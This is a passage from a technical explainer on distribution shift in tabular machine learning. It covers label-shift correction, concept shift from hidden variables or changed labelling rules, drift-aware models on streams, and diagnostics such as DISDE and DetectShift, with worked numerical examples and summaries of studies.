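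The benchmark also favors the method because strong resampling makes originally rare classes common in training, while the test set keeps its natural frequencies. A correction against the training majority therefore usually goes in the right direction. Some of the accuracy loss may come from repeated rows, which McDowell and colleagues found harmful, rather than the shift itself. DistPFN-T's gains were smaller on two tables with natural shifts, from 58.9% to 60.0% for diabetes and from 79.5% to 79.9% for income.

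As the example with concentric classes showed, the optimal rule may never predict a rare class. A high share of majority-class predictions therefore doesn't show a fault on its own. This applies to the dataset that the summary mentions as evidence of majority bias, on which TabPFN-v2 assigned 98.3% of the test rows to the majority class even though the training and test distributions were the same.

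### AdapTable's label handler

AdapTable, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AdapTable*, does estimate the test frequencies, and it works with boosted trees as well as neural networks. Kim and colleagues developed it partly because earlier work had linked changes in class frequency to accuracy losses on real tables. A small network first adjusts the confidence of each prediction, taking into account how the features in the current batch of 64 rows differ from the training data. The label handler then does the following:

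1. Divide each row's original probabilities by the training frequencies and rescale them to sum to 1.
2. Average the results over the batch, and mix in 10% of a running estimate from earlier batches.
3. Use this estimate in the standard correction formula, applied to the confidence-adjusted probabilities.
4. Average the corrected and uncorrected probabilities.

The estimate in step 2 is close to a single round of EM starting from equal frequencies. In the base example, one round gives 28% instead of 10%, so the handler underestimates the shift. Step 4 then weakens the correction further. With calibrated probabilities and no other confidence adjustment, the boundary would move only to about 0.24 instead of 1.10, and the error would fall from 15.9% to 11.9%. The smaller correction does less harm when the estimate is wrong, which is a real risk with batches of 64 rows.

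On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loans, AdapTable raised a neural network's balanced accuracy from 53.2% to 65.8%. CatBoost's balanced accuracy there barely changed (65.4% to 65.5%), but its macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, rose from 51.7% to 65.4%. Kim and colleagues write that AdapTable improved CatBoost on all six datasets, but CatBoost's balanced accuracy on the voting data fell from 80.4% to 79.6%.

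These scores can't show how much of the gain came from correcting a label shift. On the childhood lead data, CatBoost and the neural network both started with a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, which is what a model scores if it predicts the same class for every row. Any method that predicts the rare class more often can improve on that, even if the class frequencies haven't changed. Plain accuracy might fall as balanced accuracy rises, but Kim and colleagues did not use it as a main score because the classes are so imbalanced.

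They also report that AdapTable's score on HELOC would rise from 63.7% to 90.1% with perfect calibration. But their perfectly calibrated model is confident on the rows it classifies correctly and unconfident on the others, which requires knowing the labels. Ordinary calibration cannot do this because it only makes predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

AdapTable needs the training class frequencies, which a company using someone else's model may not have. *Prior-Free Tabular Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) estimates both the training and test frequencies without the training data.

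## Concept shift: what happens when the labelling rule changes

A change in class frequency adds the same constant to the log-odds at every point, so one estimated number is enough to correct it. Concept shift, by contrast, can change $p(y\mid x)$ by different amounts in different parts of the feature space.

### A boundary that turns

Let the rows form a single round cloud, $N((0,0),I)$, and let the class depend only on which side of a straight line through the origin a row lies. Now turn the line by an angle $t$ and leave the features as they were. The old and new rules disagree in two opposite wedges, each of angle $t$. The cloud is the same in every direction, so the wedges contain the same share of the rows as of the full circle, and the old rule's error is

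$$\frac{2t}{2\pi}=\frac{t}{\pi}$$

This is 16.7% at 30 degrees and 50% at 90 degrees. Label noise adds to it. Suppose a random 10% of labels are the opposite of what the line implies. The old rule then errs on 90% of the rows in the wedges and 10% of the rest, which at 30 degrees gives

$$0.9\cdot\tfrac16+0.1\cdot\tfrac56=23.3\%$$

The lowest achievable error is 10% both before and after the turn, so the shift gap is 13.3 points and the relative regret is 1.33.

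Neither $p(x)$ nor $p(y)$ has changed, because the features come from the same distribution and any line through its centre puts half of the rows in each class. The distribution of unlabelled test rows is therefore the same whatever the angle of the boundary. The density ratio is 1 everywhere, so importance weighting has no effect, and black box shift estimation correctly finds that the classes are still balanced. A model calibrated before the shift still makes its predictions with 90% confidence, but its accuracy falls to 76.7%.

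Nguyen and colleagues produced the same situation with real features by changing the labelling rule on ten datasets and leaving the features alone. TabPFN's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but their label-free shift detector barely responded. On nine of the ten datasets, its score for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

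More old data and a closer fit don't help either, because they only bring the model nearer to the old line. Suppose a tree ensemble's stepped boundary puts 3% of rows on the wrong side of the old line, all in a thin band along it. After the turn, about half of those rows lie in the wedges, so the ensemble now has them on the correct side of the new line. The gains and losses cancel, leaving the ensemble with roughly the same 23.3% error as a perfect copy of the old line. Its shift gap is smaller, 10.9 points instead of 13.3, only because it started from a higher error. The choice of model mattered a great deal under covariate shift, but here every model that learned the old rule reasonably well ends up with about the same error.

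### Missing variables

In a table, the class often depends on things that no column records, whereas people who label photographs usually judge the same pixels that the model receives. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, give this difference as the reason concept shift is common in tables and covariate shift is common in images.

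Let $c$ be a hidden variable that is either present or absent. The rule that a classifier can learn from $x$ alone is an average over it:

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sum_c p(y=1\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Suppose at some point $x$ the probability of class 1 is 0.9 when $c$ is present and 0.3 when it is absent. If 20% of the rows at that point have $c$, then $p(y=1\mid x)$ is $0.2\cdot0.9+0.8\cdot0.3=0.42$, and the best prediction is class 0. The best prediction changes to class 1 once the share passes one third. At 80%, the probability of class 1 is 0.78, so the old prediction is wrong for 78% of these rows, although $c$ affects the class as it did before.

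When the hidden variable also affects the features, it can reverse an association. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a table with a treatment column and recovery as the class, but no column for disease severity. Doctors treat severe cases more often, and severe cases recover less often. Suppose treatment raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 50% in severe ones, and doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones.

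| Share of severe cases | Recovery among treated | Recovery among untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 51% | 45% |

When half of the cases are severe, treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, even though treatment helps everybody. A classifier trained on these patients predicts recovery for both groups. When 90% of cases are severe, that prediction is wrong for most untreated patients. The effect of treatment at a given severity stays the same, but its average effect changes, as Barboza and colleagues point out for the general case. Here it rises from 15 to 19 percentage points because severe patients benefit more.

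Selection can also produce concept shift. A bank learns whether people default only if it lends to them. If loan officers reject some applicants based on impressions they don't record, a stricter policy changes the default rate among accepted applicants with identical records. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic shifts, where the process that generates a variable changes, from observed shifts, which also include shifts caused by hidden variables and selection.

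### When the mechanism or the definition changes

Sometimes the mechanism does change. Barboza and colleagues give the example of patients who develop resistance to a drug, so the same dose has less effect. They use "target drift" for a change in how the class arises from its causes, and "confounder drift" for a change in the frequency of a hidden common cause. If none of the features are effects of the class, target drift does not change $p(x)$, as in the rotation example. If some features are effects of the class, such as symptoms of a disease, their distribution may also change, so unlabelled rows can give some warning.

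The definition of the label can also change. A lender might start to count a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90, which puts more borrowers in the "defaulted" class even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

These causes need different fixes. If a hidden variable became more common, the old rows are still valid and only lack a column for that variable. If the mechanism changed, some of the old labels are misleading, and the lender has to collect new ones to replace them. If the definition changed, the lender can relabel the old rows from its payment records, which is much faster than waiting for new loans to fail.

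The table alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. In the example above, $p(y=1\mid x)$ rose from 0.42 to 0.78 because $c$ became more common. It would rise by the same amount if $c$ stayed at 20% and the probability of class 1 without $c$ went from 0.3 to 0.75. Barboza and colleagues note that when the confounder is unobserved, observational data alone cannot establish that the mechanism stayed the same. Distinguishing these cases requires outside knowledge of the drug, the bank or the paperwork.

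Whether a change comes from a hidden variable or a new mechanism also depends on what one could record. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of predicting which households receive food stamps, where each US state has its own eligibility rules. Another state's rules are a new mechanism for a model trained in one state, but if the model is trained on many states with the income limit as a column, they are just another value of that feature.

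### When no single rule suits both distributions

Inside the wedges between the old and new lines, a prediction that is right for the old distribution is wrong for the new one. Without label noise, any classifier's error rates on the two distributions must therefore add up to at least 16.7% when the line turns by 30 degrees. Training can only change how this minimum is split between them. With 10% label noise, the old line has an error rate of 10% on old rows and 23.3% on new ones, while a line turned by 15 degrees has an error rate of 16.7% on both.

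Zeng and colleagues relate this to Ben-David and colleagues' 2010 bound on test error. One term in the bound is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule in the model class can achieve. Adding rows shrinks the part of the bound that comes from sampling but does not change this term.

Adding new rows to the old ones may not move the boundary. Suppose a flexible model is trained on 10,000 old rows and 1,000 new ones, with no column to say which are which. In the wedges, where the old and new rules disagree, 83% of the rows still have the old rule's label, so the boundary stays on the old line. To move it, the developer must give each new row more than ten times the weight of an old one, or add a column for the source so that the model can learn both rules.

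Reddy and colleagues argue that a model should learn a separate relationship for each environment, meaning each place, group or period with its own distribution. Much research on shift looks instead for one relationship that holds in every environment. Reddy and colleagues base their argument on the case where a hidden variable affects both the features and the class, and its frequency differs between environments. They find that good prediction then depends on how informative the features are within each environment.

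In their simulation, the outcome rises with $x$ inside every environment, but a linear regression fitted to the pooled rows has a negative slope. Adding each environment's mean, standard deviation and quantiles of $x$ as extra columns makes the slope positive, because the hidden variable also affects the distribution of $x$. In the rotation example, those summaries are identical at every angle, so adding them would not help.

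### Recording the missing variable

If $c$ becomes a column, the concept shift turns into a covariate shift. The best rule at the point considered earlier is then to predict class 1 when $c$ is present and class 0 when it is absent, regardless of how often $c$ is present. This rule's error is 26% when $c$ is present in 20% of cases there and 14% when it is present in 80%. The old rule, without the column, has errors of 42% and 78%.

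Adding a proxy, a column that is only correlated with the hidden variable, can remove some of the concept shift. Reddy and colleagues prove this for informative proxies under their assumptions, measuring concept shift as the information the environment still gives about the class once the features are known. In their tests on benchmark tables, XGBoost reached 69.9% accuracy on shifted rows using only columns that clearly cause the outcome, and 77.0% using all columns. Extra columns also help without shift, so the better evidence is the shift gap, which narrowed from 11.3 to 8.2 points.

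The difficulties are mostly practical. Someone has to identify the missing variable and recover its values for the old rows, which must include both values of $c$. A proxy also needs a stable relationship to the hidden variable. If two hospitals use a billing code differently, adding that code introduces another concept shift. Reddy and colleagues themselves doubt that any finite set of columns could remove the problem entirely.

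### Labels from the test distribution

New labels are the most direct remedy, and even a few can reveal the problem. With 100 labelled test rows, the old rule's 23.3% error in the rotation example has a standard error of about 4 points, small enough to distinguish it from 10%. Learning the new rule is harder, because only rows where the rule changed are informative. Of 32 labelled rows, about five would fall in the wedges. That might be enough for a model that starts from the old line and only has to turn it, but not for a tree ensemble trained from scratch.

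Zeng and colleagues tested whether a language model could provide a better starting point. They used three prediction tasks from US census data: income above $50,000, living at the same address as a year earlier, and public health insurance. Training on each of 51 state-level tables and testing on each of the others gave 2,550 source and target pairs per task, or 7,650 in all. Each run worked as follows:

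1. Write every row as text, in the form "The [feature name] is [value]", with a description of the task.
2. Pass the text through a language model that returns an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Train a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source rows.
4. Choose its settings using 32 labelled target rows.
5. In some runs, continue training on 32 more labelled target rows (fine-tuning).

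The embedding network was compared with methods that used the original columns, including boosted trees. The table gives the share of pairs on which the network had the best macro F1, leaving out pairs where the top two methods were within one point of each other.

| Task | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Address | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

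On the 500 pairs per task with the strongest concept shift, embeddings alone raised the network's F1 by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for address, but lowered it for public insurance. Fine-tuning then raised the public insurance score by 5.4 points, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. Over all 2,550 insurance pairs, fine-tuning gained only 1.2 points, so the extra labels helped most on the pairs with the strongest shift.

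The fine-tuned network's lead over XGBoost came from a comparison that favoured the network, which had 64 target labels while XGBoost had 32. Zeng and colleagues also ranked the pairs by how much of XGBoost's loss they attributed to concept shift, which selects pairs where XGBoost did badly. A fairer comparison gave the embedding network 64 target labels whether or not it was fine-tuned. On two tasks, fine-tuning on half of them clearly beat using all of them to choose settings, but it made little difference for income.

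An embedding is computed from the row, so two people with identical columns get identical embeddings even if they differ in a variable the columns leave out. This counts against Zeng and colleagues' conjecture that the language model's knowledge of the world makes up for missing variables. More plausibly, embeddings arrange the rows so that a small adjustment to the network is enough. Text about the state could in principle add what the columns lack, and Zeng and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia articles on each state's economy. With fine-tuning, the text raised the score by 1.4 points on public insurance but lowered it on address. A network trained on one state has received only one such text, so it cannot have learned what a different text implies.

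### Keeping only recent rows

If the rule changes gradually, recent rows are less misleading than old ones. Suppose the true boundary is a line that turns 10 degrees a month, and a model trains on four months of noise-free rows to predict the fifth. A line fitted to all four months is about 25 degrees behind and has an error of 13.9%. A line fitted to the last month alone is 10 degrees behind and has an error of 5.6%, but it uses only a quarter of the rows.

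*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on eight synthetic and ten real datasets whose rows come from successive periods. The table shows F1 scores for CatBoost and the original TabPFN on later periods.

| Training rows | CatBoost, synthetic | CatBoost, real | TabPFN, synthetic | TabPFN, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All periods | 0.476 | 0.642 | 0.467 | 0.668 |
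| All periods, with a time column | 0.588 | 0.646 | 0.567 | 0.661 |
| Last period only | 0.564 | 0.627 | 0.574 | 0.637 |

Dropping the older rows helped on the synthetic tables, where the shifts were stronger on average, and hurt on the real ones. The real tables are small, so one period probably contains too few rows. Keeping all the rows and adding a time column worked about as well on the synthetic tables and did almost no harm on the real ones.

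### Models trained to anticipate drift

In the monthly example, a model that worked out the speed of the turn could predict the fifth month's line exactly. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, the model that Helli and colleagues built, is meant to do this. Helli and colleagues kept TabPFN's pretraining on synthetic tables but made the process behind each table change over time:

1. Draw a random causal model of the kind that CaDrift uses.
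2. Choose a few of its causal links to change.
3. Draw a second random model that takes the time as input and returns the new strengths of those links.
4. Generate rows for a series of periods, using the strengths for each period.
5. Give the network labelled rows from the earlier periods and train it to predict the later ones.

The network trains on about 30 million such tables, learning to infer how the rule has been changing and to continue the trend. The changes include covariate, label and concept shift, depending on which links change and which variables become features. On a two-feature test with labelled rows from periods 0 to 3, the network's boundary kept moving correctly through periods 4 to 6, while the ordinary TabPFN's boundary mostly stayed where it was.

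Across all 18 tables, the model's accuracy on later periods was 74.4%, against 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Most of the gain came from the synthetic tables, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4%. On the real tables, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.6% and ROC-AUC barely changed (0.820 to 0.822). The model's probabilities were better calibrated on both kinds of table. Helli and colleagues suggest that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. If the labelling rule changes abruptly after the last training row, the training data contain no sign of the change, so a model cannot extrapolate it.

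In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that the model did not close the shift gap on their 14 datasets, and that every harmful shift remained harmful. Its accuracy on shifted rows was 1.4 points lower than the ordinary TabPFN's on average, and 2.2 points lower on the datasets where the shift was harmful.

This is good evidence against using the model as general protection, but weak evidence about concept shift. The benchmark consists mostly of covariate shifts, such as training on men and testing on women, with no gradual trend for the model to extrapolate. Half of the datasets are also embeddings of images or text. In separate averages of the published figures, the model lost 2.8 points on the embeddings and gained 0.3 on the seven ordinary tables. That gain came entirely from a forest-cover table on which accuracy rose from 6.9% to 10.6%, still far too low to be useful.

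### Foundation models on drifting streams

When the rule keeps changing, the user of a tabular foundation model can replace the labelled rows in its context with newer ones. Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on five real and four synthetic streams in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models on Data Streams*. Each model predicted each row's label when the row arrived, then received the true label. The foundation models kept the latest 1,000 labelled rows as context.

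One stream, built with a generator of loan applications, is a pure concept shift because the labelling rule changes abruptly at rows 7,500, 15,000 and 22,500 while the distribution of the features stays the same. TabFM is a large model from Google. EvoAutoML, which evolves a population of conventional models, was the most accurate method that isn't a foundation model.

| Model | Mean accuracy, nine streams | Accuracy, loan stream | Time per row |
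|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 86.9% | 94.2% | 167 ms |
| TabICL v2 | 86.0% | 93.5% | 58 ms |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 83.8% | 94.7% | 599 ms |
| EvoAutoML | 81.0% | 91.8% | 37 ms |
| TabPFN v1 | 80.5% | 91.9% | 103 ms |
| Adaptive random forest | 79.1% | 87.5% | 6 ms |

Drift-Resilient TabPFN has the same size and architecture as TabPFN v1, so its 3.3-point lead suggests that training on drifting tables helps when rows arrive in order and new labels keep arriving. It also used the order of arrival as a time column, which may explain part of the gain. It came first only on the loan stream. TabFM won on the other eight streams without special training for drift, so a better base model helped more overall.

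After the first rule change on the loan stream, the foundation models recovered quickly. By the next change, the adaptive random forest had not regained even the lowest accuracy level that Verma and colleagues tracked. Recovery takes longer with a larger context because adding a few new rows to many old ones achieves nothing. Rows labelled under the old rule remain the majority until about half of the context has been replaced. On a two-feature stream whose curved boundary suddenly rotates, TabICL needed 60 rows to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy with a context of 50 rows, and 601 with a context of 1,000. The larger context gave a sharper boundary once the rule had settled. Choosing the best context size for each stretch of the stream with hindsight would have raised accuracy around the change from 87.8% to 92.3%, though this result comes from a single run on one stream.

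All of this depends on getting labels promptly. When each label arrived 1,000 rows late, Drift-Resilient TabPFN's accuracy on the loan stream fell from 94.7% to 89.8%. That is about 490 extra errors for each of the three rule changes, or roughly half of the 1,000 rows that came before the first label under the new rule. Many real labels take longer to arrive. A lender that defines default as 90 days without payment can't detect a change in the default rule from loans less than three months old.

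## Finding out which shift has occurred

A lender that suspects its loan-default model is failing has unlabelled applications immediately, a few labels some months later, and a large labelled table only after that. It can draw different conclusions about the shift at each stage.

### Comparing the features alone

Unlabelled test rows can show that $p(x)$ has changed. A two-sample test measures how much two samples differ and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both came from the same distribution. Three kinds are common:

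- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes one column and finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar rows are within each sample and between the samples, using all columns at once.
- A domain classifier learns to tell training rows from test rows. If it beats chance on held-out rows, the distributions differ.

Suppose the test features in the base example follow $0.9\,N((-1,0),I)+0.1\,N((1,0),I)$ instead of an even mixture. The training and test cumulative distributions of $x_1$ then differ by up to 27 percentage points. The best domain classifier splits the rows at $x_1=0$ and is right 64% of the time. On 100 held-out rows, half from each sample, that accuracy is 2.7 standard errors above chance.

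KS tests on separate columns miss changes in how the columns relate, such as when two independent features become correlated but keep their individual distributions. A logistic regression used as a domain classifier also misses this change because the means stay the same, but a tree ensemble can detect it.

The choice of test matters little in one dimension, where Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, found that KS, MMD and domain classifiers had similar power. When they moved the mean of one feature by 0.24 standard deviations and added columns of pure noise, a method that sorts rows into bins did as badly with 4 columns as a domain classifier did with 400.

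A tiny change can produce a small p-value when the samples are large. With 100,000 rows in each sample, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in one column's mean is 4.5 standard errors from zero, although it would hardly affect any model. The domain classifier's accuracy is a better guide to the size of the change, and its most important features show which columns changed. It's best to train the classifier without dates and row numbers, which can separate the samples perfectly without helping to predict the class.

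None of these tests can detect a concept shift that does not change $p(x)$. They can detect label shift, but only if it changes the distribution of the features. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) makes this point about MMD in an image experiment that removes examples of one class. The resulting alarm looks the same as one caused by covariate shift.

### One set of features, two explanations

The mixture above has two simple explanations. Under label shift, class 1 has fallen to 10% of the rows and the optimal boundary has moved to 1.10. Under covariate shift, the log-odds are still $2x_1$, so the boundary stays at 0. The share of class 1 is then the average of the old probabilities over the new features:

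$$0.9\cdot 0.225+0.1\cdot 0.775=0.28$$

| | Training | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of class 1 | 50% | 10% | 28% |
| Optimal boundary | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Error of old rule | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Recall of old rule on class 1 | 84% | 84% | 62% |
| Share of class 1 near $x_1=0.55$ | 75% | 25% | 75% |

Both explanations give exactly the same $p(x)$, so no unlabelled sample, however large, can distinguish them. Black box shift estimation would return 10%, but only because it assumes label shift. Moving the boundary to 1.10 lowers the error from 15.9% to 7.0% under label shift but raises it to 22.3% under covariate shift. Measuring the old rule's accuracy doesn't help either, because it is the same in both cases.

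A small number of labels is usually enough to tell the two shifts apart. In 50 randomly chosen test rows, we expect 5 members of class 1 under label shift and 14 under covariate shift. If we conclude that covariate shift has occurred when we find at least 9, and label shift otherwise, we will be wrong about one time in twenty, whichever shift occurred. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable each row's label is under the two shifts, needs a little over half as many rows for a similar error rate.

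Choosing which rows to label saves more labelling. The two explanations differ most near $x_1=0.55$, where class 1 has a probability of 25% under one and 75% under the other. Choosing between them by the majority of nine labels from that region gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time. About 7% of the test rows have $x_1$ between 0.3 and 0.8, so a few hundred unlabelled rows contain enough to label.

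These counts are for choosing between two fully specified explanations. In practice, the probabilities are estimates and the labelling rule may have changed in some third way, so a test needs more labels.

### Splitting the change in loss

With a larger labelled sample, one can estimate how much of a model's lost accuracy came from a change in the distribution of the features and how much came from a change in the relationship between the features and the label. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition).

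Let $R_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the model's average loss at $x$ when labels follow the training rule, and $R_{\text{test}}(x)$ the same when they follow the test rule. Comparing the two makes sense only where both distributions have data. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which is dense only where both of the others are:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)+p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

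The change in average loss from training to test distribution is then the sum of three terms:

1. $\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{train}}]$ keeps the training rule and moves from the training features to the shared ones. It is large if the test data contain more of the rows that were already hard in training.
2. $\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{train}}]$ keeps the shared features and changes the rule.
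3. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[R_{\text{test}}]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{test}}]$ keeps the test rule and moves from the shared features to the test features. It is large if the model does badly on rows that were rare or absent in training.

Nobody can sample from $s$ directly, but a domain classifier supplies the weights. With equal numbers of training and test rows, the calculation is:

```
pi      <- domain classifier's probability that a row is from the test set
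A <- mean loss on training rows
B <- mean loss on training rows, weighted by pi
C <- mean loss on test rows, weighted by 1 - pi
D <- mean loss on test rows
terms   <- B - A, C - B, D - C
```

The rows scored here must be ones the model didn't train on, or overfitting will look like shift. Applied to the old rule in the example above, with error rate as the loss, the method separates the two explanations even though the total change is zero:

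| Term, in percentage points | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Training to shared features | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Change of rule | +4.1 | 0 |
| Shared to test features | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

DISDE classifies the label shift as a change of rule, which is correct because $p(y\mid x)$ did change. To check for label shift itself, Cai and colleagues suggest replacing the features with the class in the decomposition. The middle term then compares losses within each class. In this example, that term is 0 under label shift and about 3 points under covariate shift, where the old rule's recall has fallen.

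They tested the method on US census data, predicting whether a person has a job. In one experiment they removed the education column, trained a model on West Virginia and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. In the others they trained on a sample of young people and tested on the general population. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost to each term. The standard errors are all below 1.3 points.

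| Training rows | Training to shared features | Change of rule | Shared to test features |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no education column | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In each case, the largest term matches how Cai and colleagues built the shift. Restoring the education column raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. Training on people of all ages raised the second model's accuracy from 66% to 73%. Reweighting the existing rows raised the third model's accuracy from 69% to 80%.

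The terms are a less clear guide to whether to collect new rows or reweight existing ones than these results suggest. Cai and colleagues read the 2.0 points in the last row as a sign that reweighting would help, but the term that is supposed to indicate a need for new data was more than twice as large. They also warn that the division between the two feature terms can be arbitrary. It is simpler to check whether the training table has any rows like the ones the model gets wrong.

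The method works poorly when the supports barely overlap, although its weights can't exceed 1, which makes them much more stable than density ratios. For two normal distributions two standard deviations apart, they keep an effective 45% of the training rows, while density-ratio weights keep 1.8%. At four standard deviations, the share falls to 7%, and the shared distribution lies midway between the centres, among rows that are unusual in both samples, so the middle term gives little information about typical rows.

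DISDE counts every loss outside the overlap as feature shift. For the model trained only on people up to 25, the shared distribution contains nobody older, so if the rule for older people had also changed, the resulting loss would still be included in the 17.2 points attributed to feature shift. The decomposition isn't valid when there is no overlap. It also needs a score that is an average over rows, which rules out F1 and ROC-AUC.

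### Finding where the rule changed

A large middle term shows that the rule changed but not for whom. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, added a search for the affected region:

1. Train a domain classifier and compute the DISDE weights.
2. Fit one model to the weighted training rows and another to the weighted test rows, so that both concentrate on the shared distribution.
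3. Pool the rows and compute the absolute difference between the two models' predictions on each.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts this difference from the features.
5. Report the leaves where the predicted difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

The search produces a short, readable description. Liu and colleagues predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using 20,000 rows from California and 4,000 from Puerto Rico. The boosted-tree model lost about 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly because the relationship between the features and income was different there. The search pointed to college graduates working roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

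They guessed that these jobs depend on language skills, and added a column for English proficiency from the original census records. The loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same column gave no significant improvement in South Dakota. The algorithm narrowed the search but can't identify a missing variable, so that step took someone who knew that most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish.

The region can also guide which rows to label. Liu and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the Californian rows plus 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows, drawn either at random or only from the region. The rows from the region raised accuracy more, and repeats with 100, 200 and 300 rows gave the same pattern. Liu and colleagues published the accuracies only as a bar chart.

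The rotation example from the previous section shows why targeted labeling should work. When the boundary turns by 30 degrees, the old and new rules disagree on a sixth of the rows, so only about 42 of 250 randomly sampled rows fall in the region where labels are informative. A targeted sample draws all 250 from that region. The new rows are then more likely to outnumber the old ones there, which moves the boundary of a flexible model.

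But the test doesn't count the labels needed to find the region. The search requires labelled test rows, and here it had thousands available, many more than the 250 it helped to place. Someone with that many labels could train on them directly. With fewer, the model fitted to the test rows becomes unreliable. Liu and colleagues saw boosted trees overfit at this step and switched to random forests.

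Overfitting matters because the search uses absolute differences between the two models' predictions, which noise inflates on average. Two models fitted to small samples will disagree somewhere even if nothing has changed. A useful control is to split the training rows at random into two sets, the same sizes as the samples being compared, and run the search on those. Both sets come from the same distribution, so any region the search finds is due to noise.

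Liu and colleagues also propose a version without the second model, which looks for regions where the test labels differ most from the old model's predictions. This search would flag rows near the boundary in any noisy table. At $x_1=0$ in the base example, the predicted probability is 0.5, so every label differs from it by 0.5, with or without a shift. Subtracting the same average difference measured on held-out training rows fixes this.

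### Testing each factor separately

DISDE measures the damage to one model. Polo and colleagues instead test the distributions themselves, with a method called DetectShift that uses the KL divergence between test and training data. The total divergence splits in two ways, which follow the two factorisations of the joint distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}=\mathrm{KL}_{x}+\mathrm{KL}_{y\mid x}=\mathrm{KL}_{y}+\mathrm{KL}_{x\mid y}$$

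One domain classifier that sees only the features estimates $\mathrm{KL}_x$, and another that also sees the class estimates $\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$. The class counts give $\mathrm{KL}_y$, and subtraction gives the other two. For the two explanations of the same features, the true values are as follows, up to rounding:

| Divergence | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}_{x}$ | 0.195 | 0.195 |
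| $\mathrm{KL}_{y}$ | 0.368 | 0.100 |
| $\mathrm{KL}_{x\mid y}$ | 0 | 0.094 |
| $\mathrm{KL}_{y\mid x}$ | 0.173 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}$ | 0.368 | 0.195 |

Four of the five divergences are positive in either case, so the diagnosis depends on which one is zero. When Polo and colleagues changed the class frequencies in two image datasets and a set of product reviews, every test detected a shift except the one for $p(x\mid y)$.

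The method computes p-values by comparing each estimate with what chance would produce. For $p(x)$, $p(y)$ and the joint distribution, it shuffles the markers that identify each row's sample. For $p(x\mid y)$, it shuffles them only within each class. For $p(y\mid x)$, it fits a model that predicts class probabilities from the features, then replaces the test labels with random draws from those probabilities.

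The shuffling tests keep the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, but the test for $p(y\mid x)$ does so only approximately. Its false-alarm rate can exceed that level by an amount that depends on how far the fitted model is from the true rule. A misspecified model could therefore make a pure covariate shift look like concept shift, the mistake the test should prevent. A flexible model makes sense here even if the deployed classifier is linear.

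A test may also fail to detect a shift because it has too little data. With few labels, the estimates of $\mathrm{KL}_{x\mid y}$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{y\mid x}$ might both be indistinguishable from zero, although at least one must be positive whenever $p(x)$ has changed and the features don't determine the class or vice versa. Reporting the estimates next to the p-values makes this visible. In simulations with 500 training rows and 500 test rows, DetectShift had more power than the alternatives to detect shifts in both conditional distributions, and about the same power for $p(x)$ and $p(y)$.

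Polo and colleagues also applied it to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, predicting whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. The divergences for $p(x)$ and $p(x\mid y)$ rose from the start. From February 2020, when the outcome window began to include the pandemic, a growing share of the total came from $p(y)$ and $p(y\mid x)$. They suggest that longer payment terms and lower interest rates were responsible, but they can't confirm this from the data.

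The KL divergence requires the test support to lie inside the training support. Chen and Xia designed their measure for cases where it doesn't. They pair the two samples by optimal transport, which moves one set of points onto the other over the least total distance, with a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. The total distance moved is the covariate shift. The concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions at paired points. If the loss and the model change smoothly, these two numbers limit how much the error can rise.

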